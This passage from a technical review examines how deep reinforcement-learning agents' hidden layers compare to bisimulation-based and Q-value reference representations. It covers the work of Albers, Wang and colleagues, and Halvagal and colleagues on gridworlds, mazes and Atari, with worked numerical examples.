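| Reward score | $\max_a \lvert R(s,a)-R(t,a)\rvert$ | states are grouped by immediate reward |
| Q-value score | $\max_a \lvert Q^*(s,a)-Q^*(t,a)\rvert$ | the layer is close to a Q*-irrelevance abstraction |
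| Transition score | $\max_a \tfrac12\sum_{s'}\lvert P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid t,a)\rvert$ | states are grouped by which states come next |

The distance in the last row is the total variation distance. It is 0 when two states lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, and 1 when they have no possible next state in common. Unlike the Kantorovich distance, it ignores how similar the next states are, so two states that lead to different but bisimilar next states have a distance of 1.

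Albers scores rewards and transitions separately for two reasons. The bisimulation metric weights the two by the discount factor, which is often arbitrary because a network may learn a task with several different values. Separate scores also show when during training a layer begins to reflect rewards and when it begins to reflect transitions. The combined score is less useful for this because discount factors are usually high, so the reward term contributes little. Albers also tried a transition score based on the Kantorovich distance but dropped it as not useful.

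The five-state task from the previous section shows how these scores behave. Suppose a layer has a single neuron that stores each state's value, which is 0.5 for A, A′ and D, 1 for B, and 2 for C. This layer correctly merges A with A′, but it also merges both with D, which is not bisimilar to either.

| Pairs | Number of pairs | Distance in the layer | Bisimulation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–A′ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
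| A–B, A′–B | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A–C, A′–C | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| A–D, A′–D | 2 | 0 | 0.375 |
| B–C | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B–D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C–D | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Over the 10 pairs, the layer's distances add up to 7 and the bisimulation distances to 4.5, so the averages are 0.7 and 0.45. The squared distances add up to 8.5 in the layer and 2.594 in the reference, and the products add up to 4.375. Therefore

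$$r=\frac{4.375-10\times0.7\times0.45}{\sqrt{8.5-10\times0.7^2}\;\sqrt{2.594-10\times0.45^2}}=\frac{1.225}{\sqrt{3.6}\;\sqrt{0.569}}\approx 0.86.$$

A layer that encodes only a state's value scores 0.86 against the bisimulation metric. It has a Q-value score of exactly 1, a reward score of 0.84 and a transition score of only 0.17. A bisimulation score between 0.8 and 0.9 is therefore weak evidence that a layer has learned the structure of its task, at least until we know what a layer that encodes only values would score.

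### The coarsest Markov state representation

Albers and colleagues call their ideal the coarsest Markov state representation (CMSR) and define it as a representation with a bisimulation score of 1. They intend this to mean that Euclidean distances in the layer are proportional to the bisimulation metric. The name comes from the theory of state abstraction, where it refers only to the coarsest grouping of states that satisfies the bisimulation conditions. Albers points out that this older notion doesn't specify how far apart the groups should be.

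There are several reasons to regard the CMSR as ideal. Like that grouping, it is enough for finding an optimal policy and stays useful after many changes to the task. It also ignores irrelevant features, so a policy built on it carries over to new values of those features. Finally, the bisimulation metric changes smoothly with rewards and transition probabilities, so small errors in estimating them move states only slightly.

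All of these advantages except the last follow solely from which states are grouped together. A layer that merged exactly the bisimilar states would have those advantages regardless of the distances between the groups, although its bisimulation score could be well below 1.

It may also be impossible to build an exact CMSR. In the five-state task, the distances from A to B (0.25) and from B to C (0.5) add up to the distance from A to C (0.75), so in Euclidean space the three states have to lie on a straight line. D has to be 0.375 from A and 0.75 from C, which puts it about 0.40 from B, but the metric requires 0.5. No layer can satisfy all these distances at once, no matter how many neurons it has. (Adding a large enough constant to every distance would allow a correlation of exactly 1, but would also separate A from A′.)

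This doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle in the gridworld that Albers and colleagues studied. When they added an auxiliary loss that pushed the layer toward the CMSR, a network with 10 hidden neurons scored 0.98, so geometry does not force the lower scores seen with ordinary training.

### The gridworld and its irrelevant feature

The main experiment uses a 3 by 3 grid with the goal in the center. Each state combines the agent's cell with the direction it faces, which gives $9\times4=36$ states. The agent can move forward or turn 90 degrees clockwise. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and everything else earns 0.

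Albers and colleagues then added a superfluous feature to the agent's observations. It takes one of five values at random and, like the house colors in their firefighting example, has no effect on anything. This gives the network $36\times5=180$ states, or 16,110 pairs of states.

Many of these states are bisimilar. Changing the superfluous feature gives a bisimilar state, and so does rotating the whole grid by a quarter turn, because the agent's actions are relative to the direction it faces. Each combination of cell and direction is therefore bisimilar to three others, and the 180 states form nine groups of 20. An ideal layer would produce nine distinct activation vectors, one for each group.

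How hard this is to learn depends partly on how the input encodes the states. All three encodings that the paper compares represent the cell and direction with 36 entries, one set to 1 and the rest to 0 (one-hot). They differ only in how they represent the superfluous feature. The table shows the distance between two input vectors when only that feature differs and when only the cell or direction differs.

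| Encoding of the superfluous feature | Only the feature differs | Only the cell or direction differs | Bisimulation score of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm: one number from 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 1 | 1.41 | 0.251 |
| One-hot: five inputs | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.087 |
| Original: one number from 0 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1.41 | 0.015 |

The last column gives the scores for the raw inputs, before any learning. States that differ only in the irrelevant feature start out close together in the Norm encoding, but in the Original encoding they can be almost three times as far apart as states in different cells. With the Original encoding, the network therefore has to undo much of the layout of its input.

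The networks in the main comparison have one hidden layer and an output layer with one Q-value per action. In the thesis, Albers trained networks with 1 to 50 hidden neurons, usually five times for each setting, and computed the reference metric from the exact reward and transition functions. Because the superfluous feature is random, the shortcut for deterministic tasks does not apply directly, so Albers solved the transport problems in full. This took several days on a computing cluster for a larger grid with 500 states.

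### Three overlapping phases

Albers and colleagues describe training as three overlapping phases. The first is a consequence of how DQN computes its training targets. For a transition from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $R$, the network adjusts its estimate of $Q(s,a)$ toward

$$R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{\text{target}}(s',a').$$

$Q_{\text{target}}$ came from the target network, a copy of the network that was updated every 50 episodes and stayed fixed in between. Before the first update, the copy was untrained and its outputs contained no information about later rewards, so the network learned little except the immediate reward. After one update, the targets covered rewards up to two steps ahead, and after two updates, up to three.

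The hidden layer follows this schedule. In a network with 50 hidden neurons and the One-hot encoding, the states in which the agent faces the goal from a neighboring cell form a separate cluster first, because they are the only states where moving forward earns an immediate reward. The reward score then peaks close to 1. After the first update of the target network, the states two steps from the reward also split off, and the reward score drops because the layer now separates states with the same immediate rewards. The score drops again at each of the next few updates. No state is more than five steps from the goal, so there are soon no new distinctions to make.

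In the second phase, which overlaps with the first, the bisimulation score rises along with the transition score. Albers suggests that the bisimulation score rises because predicting rewards several steps ahead requires representing transitions in some form. In networks with 8 hidden neurons, the hidden layer typically had a higher bisimulation score than both the input and the output. Even when the hidden and output layers contained the same clusters, the distances between clusters followed the bisimulation metric more closely in the hidden layer.

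In the third phase, the layer increasingly arranges states by their Q-values. The Q-value score, which had leveled off, starts to climb again and is close to 1 by the time the network converges to the optimal policy. In the run plotted in the paper, the bisimulation score begins to fall near episode 200, just as the Q-value score rises sharply. The bisimulation score never reached 1 in any experiment.

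The Q-value score doesn't reach exactly 1 either. Albers traces this to the reference distance, which takes the largest difference in Q-value over the actions, while Euclidean distance combines the differences for all actions. If two states differ by 0.3 in the Q-values of both actions, the reference distance is 0.3 but the Euclidean distance between their Q-values is 0.42. If they differ by 0.3 for only one action, both distances are 0.3. Even a layer that stored the exact Q-values would therefore score slightly below 1.

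### Layer size and input encoding

The layer came closest to the CMSR during training when it was just large enough for the network to learn the optimal policy, or slightly larger. With a one-hot encoding of cell and direction, fewer than five hidden neurons were enough. For the One-hot encoding of the superfluous feature, Albers and colleagues report three correlations between a score and the number of hidden neurons, leaving out networks too small to learn the optimal policy:

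| Score | Correlation with hidden layer size |
|---|---|
| Highest bisimulation score during training | −0.118 |
| Bisimulation score at the end of training | 0.272 |
| Q-value score at the end of training | −0.199 |

Their explanation for the first correlation is that a large network has enough capacity to learn the right Q-values while handling many bisimilar states separately, much like the robot that memorizes what to do for each house color. A small network has less capacity, and merging bisimilar states is an efficient way to use it.

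The other two correlations concern later training. The output layer can only form weighted sums of the hidden activations, so a network with few hidden neurons can output accurate Q-values only if its hidden layer is already arranged largely by Q-value. Small networks therefore shift more toward a Q*-irrelevance abstraction in the third phase and end up farther from the CMSR than large networks, even though they came closer to it earlier.

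The explanation is plausible, but the correlations are weak. Squaring them gives 0.014, 0.074 and 0.040, so a linear effect of layer size accounts for at most about 7% of the variation in any of these scores. The relationship also wasn't linear with the Original encoding, where the final bisimulation score was higher for medium-sized layers than for the largest ones.

The encoding had a clearer effect, particularly in large networks. Their peak bisimulation scores were highest with the Norm encoding and lowest with the Original encoding, the same order as for the raw inputs. Networks start with small random weights, so the first layer initially preserves much of its input's layout, and a large network needs to change that layout less. One network with 10 hidden neurons and the Original encoding finished training with a bisimulation score of just 0.11.

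Albers found an even stronger effect after replacing the one-hot encoding of cell and direction with three numbers: the two coordinates and the direction. A network with one hidden layer then needed more than 20 hidden neurons to learn the optimal policy. Its hidden layer learned to ignore the superfluous feature, but otherwise hardly changed the layout of its input and did not group bisimilar cells and directions. Albers argues that it couldn't group them, because no straight boundary separates the bisimilar groups in these coordinates. Even with two more hidden layers, no hidden layer came closer to the CMSR than the output layer did.

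These networks could still learn the optimal policy with enough neurons. Albers concludes more generally that we cannot use the scores to determine whether an agent has found the optimal policy or whether its network is the right size, because a successful network's score depends too much on the task and the encoding.

### Results in other tasks

A rise in the bisimulation score is hard to interpret in the 3 by 3 gridworld, because states have the same optimal Q-values exactly when they are bisimilar. A network that only learned to group states by Q-value would form the same nine groups. To separate the two explanations, Albers built an augmented version with a copy of every non-terminal state. In the copy, the best action works as before, but any other action $a$ immediately gives a reward of $Q^*(s,a)$ and ends the episode. The original and the copy have identical optimal Q-values, but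 they are not bisimilar because these other actions have different outcomes.

In this task the bisimulation score still rose early in training, while the Q-value score stayed level or fell. The network kept originals and copies apart at first, probably because it needs fairly accurate Q-values before it can learn that the two have the same value. The pattern also appeared when Albers trained a network on a fixed set of past transitions, so it was not just a side effect of the agent's gradual exploration. This is the best evidence in the thesis that the second phase involves more than learning values.

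The phases also appeared in a 5 by 5 gridworld, but the hidden layer's peak bisimulation score was no longer clearly higher than the output layer's, even in the smallest networks that learned the task.

In FrozenLake, the agent has to reach a goal on a grid without stepping into holes. Albers used a version without random slipping and added a penalty of −1 for falling into a hole. On the 8 by 8 map, the first phase took longer because the agent kept falling into holes before it had seen much of the grid. The bisimulation score then kept rising until the end of training instead of falling. As in the small gridworld, states in FrozenLake have the same Q-values exactly when they are bisimilar, but here the distances between groups are also similar under the two references. A layer that arranges its states by Q-value therefore also moves toward the CMSR. On the 4 by 4 map, grouping by immediate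 reward gives nearly the same clusters as grouping by Q-value, and the second phase wasn't visible as a separate stage.

Hallway is a harder test because the agent cannot see its full situation and has to infer where it is from what it has seen and done. Albers therefore used a network with memory and compared its activations for 500 sampled histories. The reference was a bisimulation metric between beliefs about the current state, approximated with a neural network. On the 4 by 4 FrozenLake map, the approximate and exact metrics had given very similar scores. In Hallway, the reward score again peaked and then fell in steps, and the approximate bisimulation score rose early in training. By the end, the bisimulation score was negative in the output layer, meaning that histories farther apart under the reference metric tended to be closer together in that layer.

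The evidence for the third phase is weaker in Hallway, where Albers did not compute a Q-value score and instead inferred the phase from t-SNE plots and the fall in the bisimulation score. Hallway has only 15 underlying states, and the largest fully observable task has 500, so none of these experiments shows whether the phases occur in agents that learn from images.

### Why the score can fall while the groups stay intact

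Albers and colleagues attribute the late fall in the bisimulation score to changes in the distances between clusters, rather than to the network starting to separate bisimilar states again. The CMSR and the Q*-irrelevance abstraction have the same nine groups in this gridworld, so a layer can move from one to the other without splitting or merging any groups.

The two abstractions space their groups differently. In the Q*-irrelevance abstraction, a non-terminal state is on average 0.175 from other non-terminal states with the same best action and 0.333 from those with a different one. In the CMSR, the averages are 0.141 and 0.144. A layer that separates states by best action, which is useful in a DQN, will therefore have a lower correlation with the bisimulation metric even if it keeps every group together.

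Each of the nine groups contains 20 states, which form 190 pairs, so 1,710 pairs are bisimilar. The other 14,400 pairs, 89% of the total, compare states from different groups. The score therefore depends mostly on how the layer spaces its groups, and much less on whether it merges bisimilar states.

The five-state task provides an extreme case. Take a layer that merges A with A′, keeps B, C and D separate, and puts every two groups exactly 1 apart. Its grouping is perfect. Its distances average 0.9, and its bisimulation score is

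$$r=\frac{4.5-10\times0.9\times0.45}{\sqrt{9-10\times0.9^2}\;\sqrt{2.594-10\times0.45^2}}=\frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.9}\;\sqrt{0.569}}\approx0.63.$$

The layer that stored only values scored 0.86, although it wrongly merged A with D. If training turned the layer with the perfect grouping into this one, the bisimulation score would go up while the layer lost information about what happens next.

The lower peak scores of large networks partly reflect a failure to merge bisimilar states, not only changes in spacing. Albers compared t-SNE plots for networks with 3 and 50 hidden neurons early in training. The small network tended to form one cluster per bisimilar group, while the large one often had a separate cluster for each cell and direction, or even several for the same cell and direction with different values of the superfluous feature.

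The bisimulation score cannot distinguish this failure from a change in spacing. The t-SNE plots help, since they show which states cluster together, but they can badly distort the distances between clusters. A more direct check would divide the average distance between bisimilar states by the average over all pairs. If this ratio stayed near zero while the bisimulation score fell, the groups would still be intact.

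### Is the CMSR the right ideal for a DQN?

DQN's training objective doesn't require the network to learn the CMSR. The network only has to output accurate Q-values, and once it does, distinguishing between states with equal Q-values doesn't improve its performance on that task. From this point of view, we should expect successful training in a small network to produce the late fall in the bisimulation score, and the early rise is more surprising.

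Albers and colleagues defend their ideal partly by arguing that a coarser representation may be enough to express an optimal policy but not to learn one. This is a good argument against grouping states only by their best action, but a much weaker one against a Q*-irrelevance abstraction, since Li and colleagues showed that Q-learning under a fixed exploration policy still converges to optimal behavior with that abstraction.

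A better argument starts from the order in which an agent learns. An agent cannot merge states by their optimal Q-values until it can estimate those values well. Until then, it is safer to keep states apart if they lead to different futures, as the networks in the augmented gridworld did. The CMSR is therefore a more reasonable standard for the middle of training than for the end.

At the end of training, the CMSR's extra distinctions are useful only if the rewards or transitions may later change. If the task stays the same, a trained DQN with a low bisimulation score and a Q-value score near 1 has learned what it was trained to learn.

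## Whether a closer match to the reference helps: two experiments on generalization and transfer

To test whether the CMSR's extra distinctions help when the task changes, Albers and colleagues altered the training so that a DQN's hidden layer moved much closer to the CMSR, and then changed the task. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a wide variety of agents, measured six properties of their hidden layers, and looked at which properties went along with good performance on new tasks. (A journal version of their paper appeared in 2024.)

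### A loss that moves the layer toward the CMSR

Albers and colleagues added an auxiliary loss to DQN's usual training objective. Before training, they computed the bisimulation distance $d_B(i,j)$ for every pair of states. During training, each pair has a target distance in the hidden layer,

$$d^*(i,j)=d_{\max}\,d_B(i,j),$$

where the constant $d_{\max}$ sets the overall scale. If the activations of two states are too close together, each should move away from the other by half the error. If they are too far apart, each should move toward the other by half the error. Adding up these moves over all other states gives state $i$ a target activation:

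$$z_i^*=z_i+\frac12\sum_{j\neq i}\big(d^*(i,j)-d_E(i,j)\big)\,\frac{z_i-z_j}{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert}.$$

The fraction is a vector of length 1 that points from $z_j$ to $z_i$. Suppose $d_{\max}$ is 1, so that states B and C in the five-state task should be 0.5 apart. If their activations are 0.9 apart, the error is −0.4 and each activation moves 0.2 toward the other. The auxiliary loss is the squared distance $\lVert z_i-z_i^*\rVert^2$ between the current and target activations, and training reduces this loss and the error in the Q-values together.

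The moves can add up to far more than necessary. In the gridworld, each state is bisimilar to 19 others, and all 20 should have the same activation. Considering only these 20 states, with $\bar z$ as their average activation, the formula gives $z_i^*=z_i-10(z_i-\bar z)$. This moves each activation toward the average, but ten times as far as needed. Albers suggests dividing the sum by the number of other states, or giving the loss a low weight, to keep the updates from growing too large.

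The loss is stricter than the pairwise correlation because it also requires bisimilar states to have identical activations. Albers also optimized the correlation directly, but this did not significantly improve learning on the 4 by 4 FrozenLake map.

The auxiliary loss worked as intended, raising the final bisimulation score from 0.11 to 0.98 in the network with 10 hidden neurons and the Original encoding.

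### Learning speed

On the same FrozenLake map, a network with 50 hidden neurons reached the true Q-values almost twice as fast with the auxiliary loss, and more reliably. Albers found this for several update frequencies of the target network. The loss reduced early errors less in smaller networks, probably because they already come closer to the CMSR without it.

Albers also tried two references that take less computation: an approximate bisimulation metric and the total variation distance between next states. Both reduced the errors early in training, but neither led to significantly earlier convergence. Both references give some bisimilar states a nonzero distance, so the loss keeps apart some states that the network should merge.

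The faster learning is not a practical gain, because anyone who has the rewards and transition probabilities needed for the exact metric can calculate the optimal Q-values directly. The comparison with ordinary DQN is also uneven. Bisimilar states in FrozenLake are the ones with equal Q-values, so the loss effectively gives the network something a DQN normally has to learn, namely which states should have the same outputs. It isn't surprising that this helps, and the experiment doesn't show whether the CMSR's particular spacing between groups also helps.

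### New values of the irrelevant feature

The first generalization test used the 3 by 3 gridworld with its superfluous feature. After training, Albers and colleagues drew 1,000 random values of this feature and checked whether the network still chose the optimal action in each of the 32 non-terminal combinations of cell and direction. The values came from intervals up to 1,000 times as wide as the one used in training. With the Original encoding, the widest interval ran from about −2,000 to 2,000.

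Networks trained with the loss usually chose more optimal actions when the interval was narrow or moderately wide. This makes sense because the loss explicitly pulls together states that differ only in the irrelevant feature. But the result does not favor the CMSR over a Q*-irrelevance abstraction since, as Albers points out, an exact version of either would ignore the feature and generalize equally well.

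The three exceptions were in very wide intervals, where networks trained with the loss did worse than networks trained without it. All networks remained somewhat sensitive to the feature, and even a small sensitivity matters a lot when the feature takes extreme values. If a hidden neuron has a weight of 0.01 on the feature, the largest training value, 4, changes its input by only 0.04, but a value of 2,000 changes it by 20. That shift can move a state's activation into a region where the output layer ranks another action highest. Albers and colleagues argue that this is less likely near a Q*-irrelevance abstraction, which separates states with different best actions more clearly than the CMSR does.

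Another result from the thesis supports this explanation. Among networks trained with the loss, those with 5 hidden neurons did best on average in very wide intervals. Albers had applied the loss less strongly to these networks, and their hidden layers stayed closer to a Q*-irrelevance abstraction.

Networks with large hidden layers (65 neurons, for example) generalized worse to wide intervals than smaller networks trained with the same loss. The weight of the loss decreased to zero during training, after which the networks trained on Q-values alone. The large networks then began to distinguish states by the superfluous feature again. Albers and colleagues conclude that large networks need the loss for longer, perhaps throughout training.

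The loss also hurt networks with only 5 hidden neurons, but for a different reason. Some of them no longer learned the optimal policy, so performance got worse even in narrow intervals. A layer this small has little capacity to match the CMSR's distances and still provide accurate Q-values.

Without the auxiliary loss, smaller networks generally generalized better to new feature values than larger ones. The smaller networks' hidden layers were closer to both the CMSR and a Q*-irrelevance abstraction, so Albers concludes only that coarser representations generalized better.

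### Retraining after the task changes

The second test is closer to the main argument for the CMSR. Albers made three altered versions of the gridworld, all with the same groups of bisimilar states as the original:

| Altered task | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards | moving forward in four bisimilar states costs 1 | Q-values and some best actions change |
| Transitions | rotating in four bisimilar states leads to one of two states at random | Q-values change, best actions do not |
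| Both | both changes together | Q-values and some best actions change |

Albers trained networks with 3 to 60 hidden neurons on the original task, froze the hidden layer, trained a new output layer on the altered task, and measured success by the total error in the Q-values. If the frozen layer had discarded information that the new task required, the output layer could not recover it.

The auxiliary loss helped most on the task with altered transitions, where all but the very small networks learned much more accurate Q-values. It also helped when both rewards and transitions changed. When only the rewards changed, networks with enough hidden neurons did well without the loss, but adding it let networks of every size learn the correct values.

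Very small networks, such as those with 3 hidden neurons, were again an exception on the task with altered transitions, because their hidden layer must be arranged by the new Q-values and a frozen layer cannot change.

The networks trained without the loss give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. On the task with altered transitions, those with hidden layers further from a Q*-irrelevance abstraction tended to do better. With the Original encoding, medium-sized layers, which end up closer to the CMSR than the largest ones, also did better. With the other two encodings, the largest layers did best, but their advantage may come partly from size, since they give a new output layer more activations as input.

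Arrangement by Q-value should hurt here for a simple geometric reason. With two actions, each state has two Q-values and so corresponds to a point on a plane. If a hidden layer reproduces the distances between these points exactly, its activations also lie on a plane. A linear output layer can then only compute new Q-values as weighted sums of the old ones plus a constant. It has three adjustable numbers per action to fit the values of nine groups, so it will usually fail. The CMSR doesn't tie the layer to the old Q-values in this way.

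This explanation concerns how the groups are spaced, not which states they contain. In all three altered tasks, two states have the same Q-values exactly when they did in the original task, so a Q*-irrelevance abstraction never merges states that the agent must distinguish in the new task. The experiment therefore doesn't test the case where the CMSR should have its clearest advantage, when two states have equal Q-values before the change but different ones after it. The augmented gridworld would have been a good starting point for such a test, because its copied states have equal Q-values but different outcomes.

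The benefit of the CMSR also depended on how much of the network Albers transferred. When he also copied the output layer, all sufficiently large networks trained without the loss did about equally well on the task with altered transitions. The copied output layer already grouped the states correctly, so training only had to adjust the values.

It is not clear why changing the transitions alone caused more trouble than changing both transitions and rewards. Albers suggests that the Q-values changed so little that training settled on a poor solution near the old one, but does not find this explanation entirely satisfying.

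### Six properties in an image-based maze

Wang and colleagues used a larger but still simple task. The agent sees a 15 by 15 color image of a maze, which shows the agent's position but not the goal. It can move in four directions and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Each of the 173 possible goal positions defines a separate task with the same walls and movements.

Each agent first learned to reach one fixed goal. Wang and colleagues saved its representation layer once the agent had finished 100 episodes in a row, each within 100 steps. They then froze the layers up to the representation layer and trained a new value network on top, separately for each of the 173 goals. They counted transfer as successful if the new agent learned faster than one that trained all its layers from scratch.

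To obtain different representations, they combined eight auxiliary losses, or none, with different activation functions. The losses included reconstructing the image, predicting the agent's position, and learning values for additional goals. The standard activation function, ReLU, sets negative values to zero. The alternative, fuzzy tiling activation (FTA), divides the range of each number into 20 bins and outputs one feature per bin, most of them zero. They trained 30 kinds of agent five times each, which produced 150 representations. They tested each representation on 173 goals, giving 25,950 combinations of agent and task.

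For each representation they measured six properties, using 1,000 transitions collected by an agent that moved at random.

| Property | A representation scores high if |
|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | differences in value are small relative to distances in the layer |
| Dynamics awareness | states are closer to their successors than to random states |
| Diversity | states with similar values can still be far apart |
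| Orthogonality | the activation vectors of different states are nearly perpendicular |
| Sparsity | most features are zero for any given state |
| Non-interference | learning about some states does little harm to predictions for others |

Complexity reduction and dynamics awareness are the closest to the pairwise comparisons with a reference. Let $\phi_i$ be the activation vector of state $i$ and $V(\phi_i)$ the highest Q-value that the agent's own value network gives it. Complexity reduction starts from the average ratio between differences in value and distances in the layer:

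$$L_{\text{rep}}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|V(\phi_i)-V(\phi_j)|}{\lVert\phi_i-\phi_j\rVert},\qquad \text{complexity reduction}=1-\frac{L_{\text{rep}}}{L_{\max}}.$$

$L_{\max}$ is the largest $L_{\text{rep}}$ among all representations at any point in training. If the ratio is small, the value changes gradually as the layer's output changes, so the value network has a simple function to learn. Wang and colleagues found that the average ratio distinguished representations better and correlated more closely with transfer than the largest ratio, which theory would suggest using.

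This measure depends on the scale of the activations, unlike the pairwise correlation. If we double every activation and halve the next layer's weights, the agent behaves exactly as before, but $L_{\text{rep}}$ falls by half. Differences in $L_{\text{rep}}$ between ReLU and FTA may therefore partly reflect the size of their activations.

Dynamics awareness compares the distance from each state to its successor, whose activation vector is $\phi'_i$, with the distance to a randomly chosen state $j(i)$:

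$$\text{dynamics awareness}=1-\frac{\sum_i\lVert\phi_i-\phi'_i\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert\phi_i-\phi_{j(i)}\rVert}.$$

Dynamics awareness is 0 if successors are no closer than random states and approaches 1 as successors become relatively closer. Although it depends on transitions, it measures something very different from bisimilarity. If a layer places all five states of the five-state task 1 apart, the average distance to the successor is 0.6, because C and D lead back to themselves. The average distance to a random state is 0.8 (counting the state itself as a possible choice), so dynamics awareness is 0.25. If the layer correctly merges the bisimilar states A and A′, the average distance to a random state falls to 0.72 and dynamics awareness drops to 0.17. Neither state leads to the other, so merging them does not reduce the average distance to the successor.

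So a high value on either measure doesn't mean that a layer is close to the CMSR. Dynamics awareness measures whether distances reflect how easily the agent can get from one state to another, which is useful to know when the goal may move.

### Which representations transferred

Almost all FTA representations led to faster learning than training from scratch, even for goals far from the original one. Many ReLU representations worked well for nearby goals but were worse than training from scratch for distant ones. The number of features does not fully explain the difference, since ReLU layers with as many features as FTA (640) still did worse.

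The best representations combined high complexity reduction with medium to high dynamics awareness and medium orthogonality and sparsity, and were never at the extremes. Among ReLU representations, performance clearly dropped when complexity reduction or diversity was low. These two properties were strongly correlated, so the data can't separate their effects.

The result for diversity is consistent with the retraining experiment in the gridworld. A layer has low diversity if it arranges states mainly by their value in the original task, much like a Q*-irrelevance abstraction. Such layers were less useful for new tasks in both experiments.

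The relationship looks different within the FTA group. Every FTA representation had higher complexity reduction than any ReLU representation, but the three that transferred best were among the lowest in the group on this measure. *Feature Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Miahi, 2022), a thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, reports that transfer improves with complexity reduction up to a point and then gradually declines. Miahi attributes the decline to layers becoming too specialized for the original task when they make its values extremely easy to learn.

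Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the value network with a linear function, and none of the frozen representations then did better than training from scratch. The new output layer in the gridworld experiments was also linear, so if retraining fails there, the frozen layer may still contain the necessary information in a form that a more flexible network could use.

### The Atari results

Wang and colleagues tested whether their findings held in a more complex setting, using the Atari games Freeway, Space Invaders and Breakout. They trained Rainbow, an agent that adds several improvements to DQN, on each game's default mode for 200 million frames. They then froze its representation and trained it on other modes of the same game. In Freeway, for example, some of the other modes have faster traffic and trucks. The frozen representations generally led to better performance than training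 from scratch, while random ones mostly prevented learning.

Training raised every property in all three games, except that dynamics awareness rose only in Freeway and fell considerably in Space Invaders and Breakout. Complexity reduction changed the most, with $L_{\text{rep}}$ falling from 4.18 to 0.03 in Freeway, from 6.91 to 0.23 in Space Invaders, and from 6.03 to 0.23 in Breakout.

Dynamics awareness may have fallen because it was already fairly high before training in Space Invaders and Breakout. Successive frames of a game look alike, so even an untrained network gives them similar activations. Wang and colleagues also speculate that a good agent in these games destroys most of the objects on the screen, so states throughout a well-played game may warrant similar representations. High dynamics awareness doesn't seem to be necessary for transfer in general.

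The Atari experiment provides weaker evidence about the other properties than the maze experiment does. It compares trained with untrained networks, and training changes almost everything about a network, so we can't tell which change made transfer possible.

### What the two designs can establish about cause

Albers and colleagues trained networks of the same size on the same task with and without the auxiliary loss, so they can attribute the differences in generalization to the loss. Attributing them to the higher bisimulation score is harder, because the loss simultaneously merges bisimilar states, changes the spacing between groups and supplies information about the task. To isolate the effect of the spacing, one could compare the auxiliary loss with one that only merges bisimilar states, or with one that uses differences in Q-values as target distances.

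Wang and colleagues cover far more kinds of representation, including many that fail, but they didn't set the properties directly. They also have only 150 data points on the properties, not 25,950, because each property has one value per representation. All 150 come from agents trained on the same goal in the same maze. The activation function affects both the properties and transfer performance, so it could produce a correlation between them even if the properties had no effect on transfer.

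Miahi tried to increase some of the properties directly with auxiliary losses. One, based on the Laplacian, a matrix that describes which states lead to which, should encourage dynamics awareness but produced the worst ReLU representations of all. Another loss with a very similar formula, designed to increase dynamics awareness and orthogonality, transferred as well as the best existing methods. So did a loss for complexity reduction and orthogonality. The failure of the Laplacian loss is therefore not good evidence that dynamics awareness is harmful.

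A loss can affect the same property of a representation differently in different tasks. In *Emergent Representations in Reinforcement Learning and Their Properties*, Wang (2020) trained agents to predict the next state's representation. This increased dynamics awareness in a simple maze but reduced it in a fruit-collecting task.

With image inputs, the apparent benefit of an auxiliary loss may come from altering the images rather than from the loss itself. One of the best auxiliary losses for ReLU networks in the maze trains the network to give similar representations to images that are close together in time, after randomly shifting some of the images. Wang and colleagues found that shifting the images without this loss worked about as well. In *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) similarly found that, across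 several sets of image-based tasks, auxiliary losses of this general type brought no meaningful improvement over altering the images alone.

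## Two algorithms, one maze: which states DQN and PPO represent alike

Albers, Wang and their colleagues studied only agents that learned Q-values. Halvagal and colleagues asked what changes when an agent learns a policy instead. They trained a DQN and a PPO agent with the same hidden layers on the same maze until both solved it. The DQN had similar activations for states that an MDP homomorphism merges, even though those states may need different actions. In the PPO agent, states that share a best action had similar activations.

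### Averaging similarity within groups

The measure starts from a similarity matrix over all states. From each activation vector $z_i$ we subtract the average vector $\bar z$, and then take the cosine of the angle between every two results:

$$S_{ij}=\frac{(z_i-\bar z)\cdot(z_j-\bar z)}{\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert\,\lVert z_j-\bar z\rVert}.$$

The cosine is 1 if two states deviate from the average in the same direction and −1 if they deviate in opposite directions. These networks' activations are never negative, so without subtracting the average, all the vectors would point in broadly the same direction and every pair would look similar.

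The reference is a partition, meaning a sorting of the states into groups. Let $E$ be the set of pairs that the partition puts in the same group. The score compares two averages:

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}S_{ij}\qquad\text{against}\qquad\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}S_{ij}.$$

If the first is clearly higher than the second, the layer represents equivalent states as more alike than an average pair.

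This measure needs only group labels, so it takes much less work than a correlation with a bisimulation metric, which requires solving transport problems. It also avoids a problem Albers and colleagues had, where the score fell because the layer changed the spacing between groups but not the groups themselves. However, the measure doesn't account for how far apart the groups should be, and it barely changes when a layer merges too many states.

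The five-state task makes this concrete. A and A′ are the only bisimilar pair, so the first average is just their similarity.

| Layer | Pairwise correlation with the bisimulation metric | Similarity of A and A′ | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron that stores the state's value | 0.86 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Correct groups, all equally far apart | 0.63 | 1 | −0.24 |

The group average barely distinguishes the two layers, although the first wrongly merges D with A. Wrongly merged pairs affect the comparison only through the overall average, where many other pairs dilute their effect.

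Halvagal and colleagues list their reliance on cosine similarity as a limitation and suggest that CKA or mutual information might reveal other structure. They also assume that each observation corresponds to one state, so the method would have to be extended for agents with memory or a partial view of their surroundings.

### The labyrinth and its two partitions

The maze comes from a mouse experiment that Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. They built a branching labyrinth with 63 T-junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which had a water port. Thirsty mice learned the six correct turns from the entrance to the port after about ten rewards.

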